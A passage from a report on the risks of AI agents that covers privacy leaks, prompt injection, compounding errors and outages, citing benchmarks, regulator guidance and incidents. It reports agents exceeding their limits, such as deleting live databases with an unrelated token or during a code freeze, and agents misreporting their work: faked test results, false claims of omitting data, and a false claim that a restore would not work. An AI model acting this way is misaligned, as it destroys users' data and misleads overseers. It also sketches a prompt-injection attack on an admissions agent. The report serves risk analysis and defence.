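1. It collects too much. To adjust the grade, it needs only the dates of the absence and confirmation that the cause was medical. It reads the whole letter, including the line about her mother, then emails the applicant to ask for her full hospital records.
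2. It keeps a memory between cases. The agent saves "epilepsy, allow for absences" in its long-term memory. Four years later she applies for a postgraduate course without mentioning her health, and the note affects her score.
3. It passes data to another tool or agent. The university also runs a scholarship agent, which needs her grades and family income. The admissions agent forwards the whole application, including the letter.
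4. It writes to the wrong person. Two applicants share a surname, and the agent sends its question about the seizures to the other one.
5. Its log keeps a copy. The software records the full text of every tool call, so IT contractors can read the letter long after admissions close.
6. It changes her record wrongly. The student record has no box for epilepsy, so the agent ticks "learning disability". Nobody outside the university has seen anything, but she now has a false health record.

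All of these leaks can happen without an attacker. Most happen because the agent misjudges what the setting allows it to share, while the log copies the letter because engineers designed it to. An attacker could cause some of the same leaks by deceiving the agent, or bypass it and break into the database directly. The remedies differ because a model with better judgement would send fewer misdirected emails but would not protect against a stolen password.

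### How often agents misjudge what to share

The most useful test of misjudgement is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, published by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea in June 2026. Baek, Noh and colleagues gave agents 12 routine tasks with no attacker involved. The agents welcomed new employees, arranged meetings, handled refunds, booked flights and wrote public help pages from customer support records. Each task mixed material the agent needed with material it should not pass on.

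The researchers sorted the possible failures into five kinds:

- Data awareness: the agent fails to recognise something that is sensitive wherever it goes, such as a password.
- Audience awareness: it sends information to an unsuitable recipient, even if the information would be harmless elsewhere.
- Policy compliance: it breaks an explicit rule about handling data.
- Data minimisation: it retrieves, keeps or passes on more than the task requires.
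- Access-boundary awareness: it opens records or systems that lie outside the task.

The institutes tested three unnamed large models. Each institute built its own version of the tasks and ran every model ten times on each task, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained a particular password. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea.

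The agents completed the task correctly and safely in 189 (27%) of the 703 runs that finished within the limits. They broke at least one safety criterion in 42% of the runs where the grader could assess safety. The safest model did so in 21% of its runs, and the other two did so in 51% and 55%.

Task performance did not predict safety. In one task, a pushy customer asked who had supplied a delayed laptop and at what price. In all ten of Singapore's runs, two of the models met every requirement of the task but also broke a safety criterion, while the third model never broke one.

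The agents usually recognised passwords and access keys as sensitive. They did worse when a user pressed them or the context was subtler. For example, they left customers' details in when turning internal support records into a public page. The neurologist's letter is probably one of these harder cases, because a diagnosis in a paragraph of prose is less obviously sensitive than a password.

Two other failures are directly relevant to the applicant. In the employee task, agents sometimes guessed an email address, which may belong to a stranger, instead of looking it up. They got one new employee's address wrong in eight cases. In a refund task, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, then included them in its message to the customer and reported that it had left them out. A university that wants to know what its agent disclosed therefore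 has to check the messages themselves rather than rely on the agent's report.

Baek and colleagues did not break the rates down by type of failure. Many of the protected items, such as supplier prices and server addresses, were not personal data, so 42% is not a rate of privacy breaches. The setting also made a large difference. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the safest model was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs but only 35% of Korea's. A university would learn more from testing an agent on copies of its own systems, with invented applicants, than from either figure.

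### Leaks between agents and from memory

Baek and colleagues tested agents working alone. When several agents share a job, users never see most of what the agents write, so anyone who audits only the final emails will miss it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a faultless appointment confirmation but had already sent the patient's complete medical record to the agent that verified the booking.

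One benchmark tests AI agents in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. Each scenario includes sensitive facts, only a few of which the task requires. Disclosing any of the others counts as a leak. Across 4,979 runs with five models, single agents leaked in their final output 43.2% of the time. Teams of agents leaked in their final output 27.2% of the time, but they also leaked in 68.8% of their messages to each other and 46.7% of their shared memories. An auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed about three in five of the team runs that contained a leak.

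These rates depend on a strict standard, because El Yagoubi and colleagues count an unnecessary fact as leaked even if it only passed between two agents in the same organisation. That seems right for the scholarship agent, which has no need for a diagnosis, but harsh where two agents split a job that one clerk would do. The scenarios include attacks as well as ordinary use, and the models date from 2024. The gap between final outputs and internal messages is more likely than the rates themselves to hold for newer models, because it appeared in all five models and all four fields.

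The main benchmark for privacy breaches involving a model's memory is CIMemories, which Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025. It gives a model a stored profile of an invented user and a task such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), every pairing of a stored fact and a task is labelled by whether sharing the fact is appropriate. Sharing medical history in a loan application, for example, is labelled inappropriate. The highest violation rate among leading models of the time was 69%.

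*Privacy Collapse* warns that when an organisation trains a model further on its own material to make it more helpful, the model can start bringing up stored details without being asked, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A university that trained its admissions agent to write warmer emails would need to repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can deliberately cause the same leaks through prompt injection, by planting an instruction in something the agent reads, like the hidden line in the builder's invoice. Engineers can label a document as untrusted, but the label's effect depends on how the model interprets it, so the model can still treat a sentence in the document as an order.

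A chatbot that follows planted instructions may give its user a bad answer, while an agent may act on them. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that agents also gather material from several outside sources with little supervision. The planted text may be in a web page, an email, an image, a message from another agent or even a tool's description. If the agent saves it to long-term memory, it can affect later cases after the original document is gone. In an early test that they cite, GPT-4 working as an agent was vulnerable 24% to 47% of the time, though that model is too old for the figures to be much use in judging current ones.

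An agent is most exposed to data theft when it reads outside documents, holds private data and can send messages. An attacker can use the documents to give the agent instructions and the messages to get the data out. For example, a dishonest applicant's reference might contain a hidden instruction to email other applicants' medical letters to an outside address. If the agent could not send email, the instruction might still distort its summary of the reference, but the attacker would not receive the letters.

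All four example agents have all three features. The donations agent is probably the most exposed, because it searches the web, where anyone can publish a page it might find. By contrast, someone who plants text in a claim or an application usually has to submit it under a name, which deters some people.

The university could divide the work between agents. One would read the reference, without access to email or other applicants' files, and pass on only a few fixed entries, such as a predicted grade. A field that accepts only a letter from A to E cannot carry a planted instruction. But the university would lose the referee's description of the applicant, which is the main purpose of a reference.

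### Four recent data exposures

The largest recent exposures around AI systems had more ordinary causes. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a website where a chatbot called Olivia screens McDonald's job applicants. They first tried prompt injection, which failed, according to HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail*. They then guessed the password, "123456", of an old test account at Paradox.ai, the company behind the chatbot.

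Once inside, they found a flaw that let them open records they had no right to see, as Communications of the ACM explains. Together, the password and the flaw exposed 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a blog post in which Paradox.ai said that the system held chats, not job applications, that the researchers had viewed only five chats with candidates' information, and that it was confident no other outsider had used the account. The 64 million is therefore the number of records an intruder could have reached, not the number of people whose data was taken, and anyone who applied twice may be counted twice. Poor security caused the exposure, though the chatbot had helped to collect all those records in one place.

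The Singaporean food company Bee Cheng Hiang exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers on 25 April 2026. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reports that an employee had asked an AI tool to write a program for sending a mass email, but had not asked it to hide recipients from each other. The program sent the email in batches of 1,000, and everyone in a batch could see each other's addresses. The employee had tested the program by checking the activity logs, but had not looked at the test email.

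Singapore's data protection commission blamed human error, not a malfunction in the tool. That seems slightly generous, since a careful programmer would have hidden the addresses without being asked. But anyone who looked at the test email would have seen the problem. The agent did not act on its own here, because a person ran the code that the tool wrote.

In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced the first breach reported to it in which someone had used an AI agent. The attacker's agent logged in to an organisation's application, searched for flaws and found one that let it change personal data and open invoices, according to *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). The agency did not say how many people the breach affected, and it had not yet analysed the organisation's account.

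A month later, researchers at Cybernews found that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files exposed. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that these included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, though nobody had confirmed any malicious access. This was another failure of ordinary security, but it shows why the admissions agent's log needs as much protection as the applications.

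None of these four cases involved an organisation's own agent misjudging what to share. Such leaks may still be common, because a single email to the wrong applicant rarely makes the news and the university may never notice it.

### Claims, benefits and donor records

Insurance claims contain more private information than they seem to. A photograph of a flooded kitchen may show medicines on the counter. Joint policies carry a more serious risk. Suppose a couple separates after domestic abuse, and the woman gives the insurer her new address so that it can pay her share of an old claim. If an AI claims agent sends both policyholders a settlement letter with all the details on file, it reveals her address to her former partner. A check for misaddressed letters would not catch this, because each letter went to a policyholder at the correct address.

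The benefits agent holds health and disability records, and information about people who never applied for benefits, such as a claimant's lodger. Its queries can also expose personal data. If it asks the address register about a tenant and gives "disability housing support" as the reason, the register's staff learn that the tenant may be disabled, which they did not need to know. A false entry is worse here than in a shop's database. If the agent wrongly records in its memory that a claimant's partner has moved in, the error could affect every later review of the claim.

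The donations agent may reveal sensitive information by disclosing only a donor's name. Bee Cheng Hiang's mistake showed customers which other people bought its food. The same mistake by an HIV charity would suggest something about each donor's health, perhaps wrongly, since many people give because of a friend or relative. The agent could also disclose personal data through its web searches. To match a gift, it might search for a clinic together with the donor's name and illness, and the search company would receive all three.

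### What data regulators say about agents

Regulators have mostly applied existing law to agents. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists texts published between November 2025 and March 2026 by four regulators: the European Data Protection Supervisor, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Spain's AEPD and Turkey's data protection authority.

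The ICO published its report on 8 January 2026. It does not present the report as guidance or formal regulatory expectations, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes, but the law the report discusses is binding. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO says an organisation remains responsible for what its agent does with personal data. The organisation needs a clear purpose for that data, and it should not give an agent access to something merely because it might be useful later. The ICO also warns against defining a purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. A university could justify reading the neurologist's letter to assess an application, but "supporting students" would be too vague a purpose.

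UK law gives extra protection to data on health, religion and ethnicity. The ICO points out that an agent may infer such information even when its task doesn't involve it, and expects organisations to assess this possibility beforehand. The charity, for instance, would have to consider what its agent could infer from a list of gifts. If a deployment is likely to put people's data at high risk, the organisation must carry out a formal impact assessment.

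People also have a right to have false data about them corrected, but correcting it is harder when an agent draws on many sources. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a tenant on incorrect information. If the agent has already drawn further conclusions from the error, staff may struggle to find where the error started or what else it affected. The same problem could arise for the applicant with the false "learning disability" entry if the scholarship agent had already copied it.

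The organisations that the ICO consulted disagreed about how much data an agent should have access to. Many wanted people to choose in advance which data it could use for each purpose. Others preferred to give it wide access from the start, because context helps it perform better. The ICO accepts that restricting access may limit what agents can do, but still expects organisations to manage that access. The six cyber security agencies are stricter and advise against using agents for sensitive tasks.

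The AEPD's 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is more practical. According to Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), adding an agent often changes how an organisation processes data so much that it must reassess its compliance, so the university could not rely on an assessment it had made for its old admissions database. Pearl Cohen reports that the guidance's recommended measures include filtering data, replacing names with codes, dividing memory into compartments and strictly limiting how long the agent keeps it. After the September breach, the AEPD also told organisations to include AI-assisted attacks explicitly in their risk analyses and to check whether their response procedures were fast enough.

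### Three remedies and what each one prevents

There is little published evidence on how well these measures work for agents, but they can be checked against the six points where the applicant's letter could leak.

| Point of exposure | Keeping the letter out of reach | Read-only access to records | Short retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting too much | Prevents the agent from reading it | No effect | Limits how long the excess stays |
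| Memory between cases | Prevents it | Helps only if it covers the agent's memory | Prevents later use, once deleted |
| Passing it to tools or agents | Prevents it | Little effect | Cannot recall copies already sent |
| Writing to the wrong person | Prevents disclosure of the letter | No effect if the agent can still send email | No effect |
| Copies in logs | Prevents them | No effect | Limits how many build up |
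| Wrongful changes to records | Removes one source of error | Prevents direct changes | No effect, and may delete the evidence |

Keeping data out of the agent's reach, an application of least privilege, prevents exposure at more points than other safeguards do. Telling the agent to be discreet is much weaker. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that agents often disregard privacy instructions when they coordinate with each other. An agent may also reveal a fact without mentioning it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether an observer could tell from a model's answer which facts about a user were in the model's memory. In at least one case, the observer did better than chance at telling whether the memory held a fact that the answer never discussed.

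Read-only access stops an agent from changing records, but doesn't stop it from leaking them. It would prevent the admissions agent from ticking the wrong box, and would prevent similar errors in a benefits record. But an agent with read-only access to every file could still leak them all if it can send email. The charity would also have to restrict the donations agent's web searches, because each search sends text to an outside company.

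Deleting data sooner limits how much a breach exposes, but doesn't make a breach less likely. Suppose 1,500 applicants a year send the university medical letters, half of them in the month before the deadline. If the agent's memory and logs keep everything for five years, an intruder could find 7,500 letters. If they kept letters for only 30 days, the intruder would find about 750 on deadline day and fewer than 100 in a quiet month. The university would also have to delete the copies in backups and in other agents' memories. It would still need enough of a record to answer an appeal, perhaps the decision and the reason for the adjusted grade, but not the letter itself.

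It would probably be best for an admissions officer to read the letter and enter "seven weeks' absence, medical, confirmed" in the application. The agent could then adjust the chemistry grade without learning the diagnosis or anything about her mother. At five minutes a letter, this would take staff 125 hours a year. Some staff would also occasionally send an email to the wrong person.

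## System failures: how small errors build up over a task

An agent can make a mistake early in a task and carry it through every later step, even if it does each of those steps correctly.

### A pledge recorded as income

Suppose a supporter promises an aid charity £30,000 for a mountain clinic, in three yearly payments starting next April, and the charity's donations agent records the £30,000 as received. Charity Digital's *What is agentic AI and what new risks does it pose?* warns charities about this mistake, because trustees who overestimate the charity's funds may make bad decisions.

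Other kinds of error can follow. The income form requires the date the money arrived, so the agent invents one by copying the date of the letter. When it pays the clinic, it enters the charity's main account in the payment tool instead of the clinic's fund. The fund was almost empty, so a payment from it would have failed. The agent's plan has no step for comparing recorded income with the bank statement, yet it tells the trustees that it has checked the month's income against the bank. The charity has spent £30,000 that it needed for wages. This is a system failure rather than an unauthorised action, because the clinic is on the approved list and the supporter chose it.

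When agents fail while carrying out a reasonable plan, they most often do so by using wrong inputs, according to Li and colleagues' review of agent-safety benchmarks. Typical examples are the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer.

An agent can also base a conclusion on its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a small experiment to run on other models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could use, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

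### The arithmetic of many steps

If an agent has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, and a task has *n* steps, the chance *P* that the whole task is free of error is:

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete two steps without error 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99) and 20 steps 82% of the time. If an insurer used such an agent to handle 10,000 claims of 20 steps each, about 1,800 claims would contain at least one error.

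| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The formula depends on two assumptions that are not quite true of real agents. The first is that errors are independent, so a claim that has gone well so far is as likely as any other to go wrong at the next step. The second is that neither the agent nor anyone else corrects an error.

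Agents can greatly reduce the number of faulty results by correcting their own errors during a task. If the claims agent rereads the invoice and its own entries after each step and corrects half of its errors, its effective success rate rises to 99.5% per step and the number of faulty claims falls to about 950. Correcting nine errors in ten would leave about 200 faulty claims.

A mistake has to be corrected before it leaves the organisation. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents into simulated workplaces. In one task, GPT-6.2 Astra played a programming director at a television station, and in two of three runs it offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. In one of those runs it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read the email.

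The result also changes when errors share a cause. Suppose the insurer's agent still makes 2,000 errors in 200,000 steps, but all of them occur in the 1,000 claims with blurred invoices, where it gets 10% of steps wrong. About 880 of those claims would contain an error, and the other 9,000 claims would contain none. The average error rate is the same, but about half as many policyholders are affected, and the insurer can address the problem by sending blurred invoices to a claims handler. A shared cause can also be much worse than independent errors. If the repair-price tool has an out-of-date table, every claim that relies on the tool could be wrong.

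The formula also treats all errors alike. A misspelt street name in a letter counts as much as a payment to the wrong account, so the 1,800 claims with an error may not all cause someone a loss. An estimate of *p* for only the few steps that move money or decide cover would be more useful to the insurer.

### Right on average and right every time

Suppose the donations agent writes a monthly income report for the trustees and gets it right 90% of the time. If each month is independent, the chance that eight reports in a row are all correct is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers measure this kind of reliability with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* attempts. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the share that the agent completes at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@k makes an unreliable agent look good because one success is enough.

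Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistent they are. One might have a 90% chance of getting any claim right, while another might always succeed on nine of ten equally common types of claim and always fail on the tenth. If each agent attempts every claim eight times, the first would get 43% of claims right on all eight attempts and the second would get 90%. The second agent would be better for the insurer, because the insurer can learn which type of claim to leave to staff. With the first, two policyholders with identical claims may get different results.

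Real systems seem to fall between these extremes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested language models on judging contracts against written company policies, with ten runs for each pair. With a plain prompt, 76.1% of decisions were right on a single run and 69.1% were right on all ten. If every decision had carried the same independent risk of error on each run, only about 7% would have been right on all ten. Unstable decisions clustered around ambiguous clauses, which suggests that rewriting those clauses would help more than running the model again.

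### Customer service and simulated workdays

The main test of customer service agents is τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds under a company's rules. The benchmark dates from 2024 and its early results are out of date, but in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran it on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the latest. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the rest. They also ran GAIA, a set of 165 general research tasks.

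The consistency score for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if all succeed, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low to modest for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Agents handled simulated faults well, such as a tool that timed out, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning. This is a problem for an insurer, for example, because customers describe the same kind of leak in different words.

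The results on following rules were better. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The claims agent does similar arithmetic on every claim, when it subtracts the excess and checks the total against its limit. Ordinary software can do the subtraction without error, so the insurer has little reason to leave it to the model.

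An agent that could identify its likely errors could refer those cases to a person. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to how often they are right. But a model that reports 90% confidence on every claim and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, and the insurer still can't tell which claims to check. Newer models were generally better at telling likely successes from likely failures in customer service, but not on the research tasks.

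*CoworkerBench*, from November 2026, covers more recent models and a wider range of work. An agent spends a simulated day in one of 60 occupations, and another language model plays its colleagues. Barres and colleagues wrote 100 tasks with 566 checks. Each check covers one thing the agent must or must not do, and the agent passes a task only if it passes all of its checks. They ran 11 models, most at two levels of reasoning effort, three times on each task.

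GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort performed best, passing 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Among the tasks with three graded runs, it passed 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. If every run had an independent 68.2% chance of passing, regardless of the task, those figures would have been about 97% and 32%. So much of the failure is concentrated in particular tasks, including the 16% that Astra never passed. On another 34%, it passed some runs and failed others.

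Many of the failures in these figures would count in this report as unauthorised actions or privacy breaches rather than system failures. On average, the models passed 92.8% of the checks that an agent could meet alone with the material it had, 80.1% of those on whether its statements and promises were true, and 69.7% of those that depended on other people, such as waiting for approval or keeping a confidence.

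The failure rates are probably higher than an employer would see on ordinary work, because the final set included only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. But the grading model's errors lowered the measured rates. In a sample of 150 runs, it passed eight that human reviewers failed and agreed with them on the rest.

Professionals who took the agent's place without AI help also struggled, passing every check on only 6.2% of workdays. The comparison is hardly fair to them, because they were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. Still, a 50% pass rate on these tasks does not by itself show that the agent is worse than the staff it would replace.

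### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had about as much background as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help. The two best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

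Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, so a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the tasks were usable. Someone would then have had to find and fix the mistakes. They dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks are those that are still hard for models.

The November round included newer models, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. This suggests that relying on an agent to check its own work is risky.

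Epoch's tasks are more open-ended than most insurance claims, and its staff graded the work of a single organisation. The leading models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis. The claims agent's work is closer to these, while the donations agent's choice between two projects is closer to the tasks that need judgement.

### Errors that pass between agents

Suppose an insurer uses three agents in sequence to read documents, check cover and pay claims. The first misreads a plumber's invoice for £1,340 as £1,840 and passes on only the figure. The other two work correctly from that figure, and the policyholder gets £1,590 instead of £1,090. Neither of the later agents could have noticed the mistake, because neither saw the invoice.

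Li and colleagues call this a cascading failure and distinguish it from a coordination failure, in which agents' actions conflict. For example, one of the charity's agents might cancel a payment because the clinic's fund is short, and another might notice the missing payment and send it again. Both would be following their instructions, so testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

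The insurer could send the invoice with the figure, so that the paying agent can read the invoice again. This would make cascades less likely, but it would also expose the policyholder's address and bank details to an agent that may not need them. For amounts and dates, it might be better to have two agents read the document independently and refer any mismatch to a person.

Adding an agent to check the others' work is a common remedy, but how well it works depends on what the checker looks for. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 records from *CoworkerBench* and judge whether the agent had handled the day well, without seeing the list of checks. Four of the five rejected only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. When a model approved a failed run, its reasons left out the mistake in 47% of cases and described the mistaken act as correct in 39%. In the remaining 14%, the model identified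 the problem but approved the run anyway.

Most of those mistakes concerned approval and discretion, so a checker might catch misread invoices more often. If it caught 30% of the insurer's 1,800 faulty claims, 1,260 would remain. The independence assumption fails here as well, because agents built on similar models tend to overlook the same things. The model that graded the benchmark was given specific checks, and it matched the human reviewers' verdict on 94.7% of the sampled runs. A checking agent should therefore get a list of questions, such as whether the invoice total matches the amount entered, rather than a general request to review the claim.

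### Whether better models will remove the problem

There is a reasonable case that errors of this kind will become less common. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, wrote that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). The rise in the top Epoch score from 65% to 82% within weeks also suggests improvement, if the two rounds are comparable.

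Reliability has improved more slowly than ability. Rabanser and colleagues found only small overall gains over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. The newest models they tested predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so reliability may have improved since. But Astra's results in *CoworkerBench* still show a large gap between passing a task once and passing it every time. More reasoning effort closed only part of this gap, cutting failures to do something required by 30% and failures to hold back from something forbidden by 10%.

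Not every organisation will use the best models. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that in ORGWorld, another test built on simulated workdays, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed less than 20%. A charity that chose a cheaper model could get results far below the best published scores.

Better models also encourage organisations to delegate longer tasks. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right, rather than 99%, would leave about 200 faulty claims in 10,000 instead of 1,800. If the insurer then gave it tasks of 200 steps, such as managing a flood repair from first call to final invoice, 18% of those tasks would again contain an error.

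Better models will most likely make simple slips rare on short, well-defined tasks, but errors will probably persist in longer work and wherever instructions are ambiguous. Some of the remaining gains may come from the software around the model. *FIRE* (2026) gave agents extra rules based on earlier failures. With the model Sol, the rules mostly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already do. The share of tasks completed in both of two attempts rose by 9.2 percentage points, while the share completed at least once rose by only 1.2.

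An organisation can test its own agent by running the same tasks several times. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial firms do this, setting the minimum acceptable results before testing and doing more runs where mistakes would be more serious. If the claims agent settles 20 varied trial claims without an error, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%, the insurer would need about 300 consecutive claims without an error.

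## System failures: how faults reach connected systems and whole caseloads

An agent that misreads an invoice pays one policyholder the wrong amount. The damage is far larger if the agent deletes the database of all claims, if a service it shares with thousands of other users stops working, or if it applies one wrong rule to the whole caseload. Coding agents have deleted live databases in at least two well-documented cases. The best evidence on wrong rules comes from older government systems without language models.

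### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

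The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it came across a login credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. This required an access token, a stored key that lets software act on an account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the company's account at its hosting provider, Railway. With a single command, the agent deleted the live data and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

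Few safeguards stood in the agent's way. Its instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but that rule was only text for the model to read. Railway's dashboard held every deletion for 48 hours so that customers could undo it, but its API, the interface that other software uses, deleted immediately. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that tokens with narrower access existed, though the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. Crane says Railway had no way to limit a token. Either way, PocketOS's token had maximum access.

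Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because a language model will write a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. The record of the command is much better evidence.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a 30-hour outage and says the company had its data back two days later. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and it recovered everything. It has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

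Under the test for classifying incidents, this was an unauthorised action first, since nobody had asked for a deletion, and a system failure second. The same applies to the July 2025 deletion at SaaStr, a business community run by Jason Lemkin. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It also produced fake test results. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the old version would not work, but he restored the data, as Fortune (2025) reported.

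Both victims were misinformed about whether they could recover their data. Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a restoration, and Railway's dashboard made the backups look unavailable when copies still existed. A charity whose donations agent has emptied the donor database should therefore call the hosting company before retyping records.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. That would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss, but PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, and one token that worked in both places made the separation useless.

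### Outages and floods of requests

An agent also stops when something it depends on stops. *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026) reports that requests to many of Anthropic's models failed more often than usual for 1 hour and 18 minutes that day. A partial failure like this, in which some requests still succeed, can be worse for a claims agent than a complete one. Suppose the agent pays a claim and then loses its connection to the model before it records the payment. When it restarts, it finds the claim still marked unpaid and pays again. The insurer can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the payment software rejects the second request.

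When a supplier fails, every organisation that relies on it stops at the same moment. A second supplier helps, but the insurer would need to test that supplier's model beforehand, because models differ in how often they exceed their authority.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had a much longer outage. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* explains that traffic reached a new peak in August 2026 and a component in one data centre could not keep up. Logins began to fail, then other services, and the outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, partly because programs kept resending failed requests. The newsletter Main Branch reports that traffic to one service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000, and blames a bug in the code editor VS Code.

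Simple arithmetic shows how retries can do this. If a share *f* of requests fails, and every program tries again until it succeeds, then:

average attempts per request = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

If programs retry every failed request until it succeeds, traffic doubles when half of requests fail and rises tenfold when 90% fail. The extra traffic then causes more failures. If each program gives up after three attempts, a 90% failure rate produces only about 2.7 attempts per request (1 + 0.9 + 0.81). GitHub is now limiting retries and varying how long programs wait for a reply.

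Agents probably added to GitHub's load, although GitHub does not say they caused the outage. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic work. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* says the company planned in October 2025 for ten times its capacity and by February wanted thirty times. An outage on 8 June is even harder to attribute to agents. GitHub (2026) blames abusive automated requests, which made about 17% of signed-out visits to the affected pages time out, but ordinary scripts could have sent them.

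An outage at Amazon is more closely linked to an agent, though Amazon disputes the link. The Financial Times reported that engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Standard's summary of the story, this interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Amazon says the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. The two accounts of the cause are compatible, because loose access controls do harm only when someone or something uses the excess access, and Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro did.

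### One wrong rule for everyone

When software misapplies a rule, the error affects everyone's cases, not only those handled by one mistaken caseworker. Three government systems, all of which automated decisions without language models, show how long such errors can continue.

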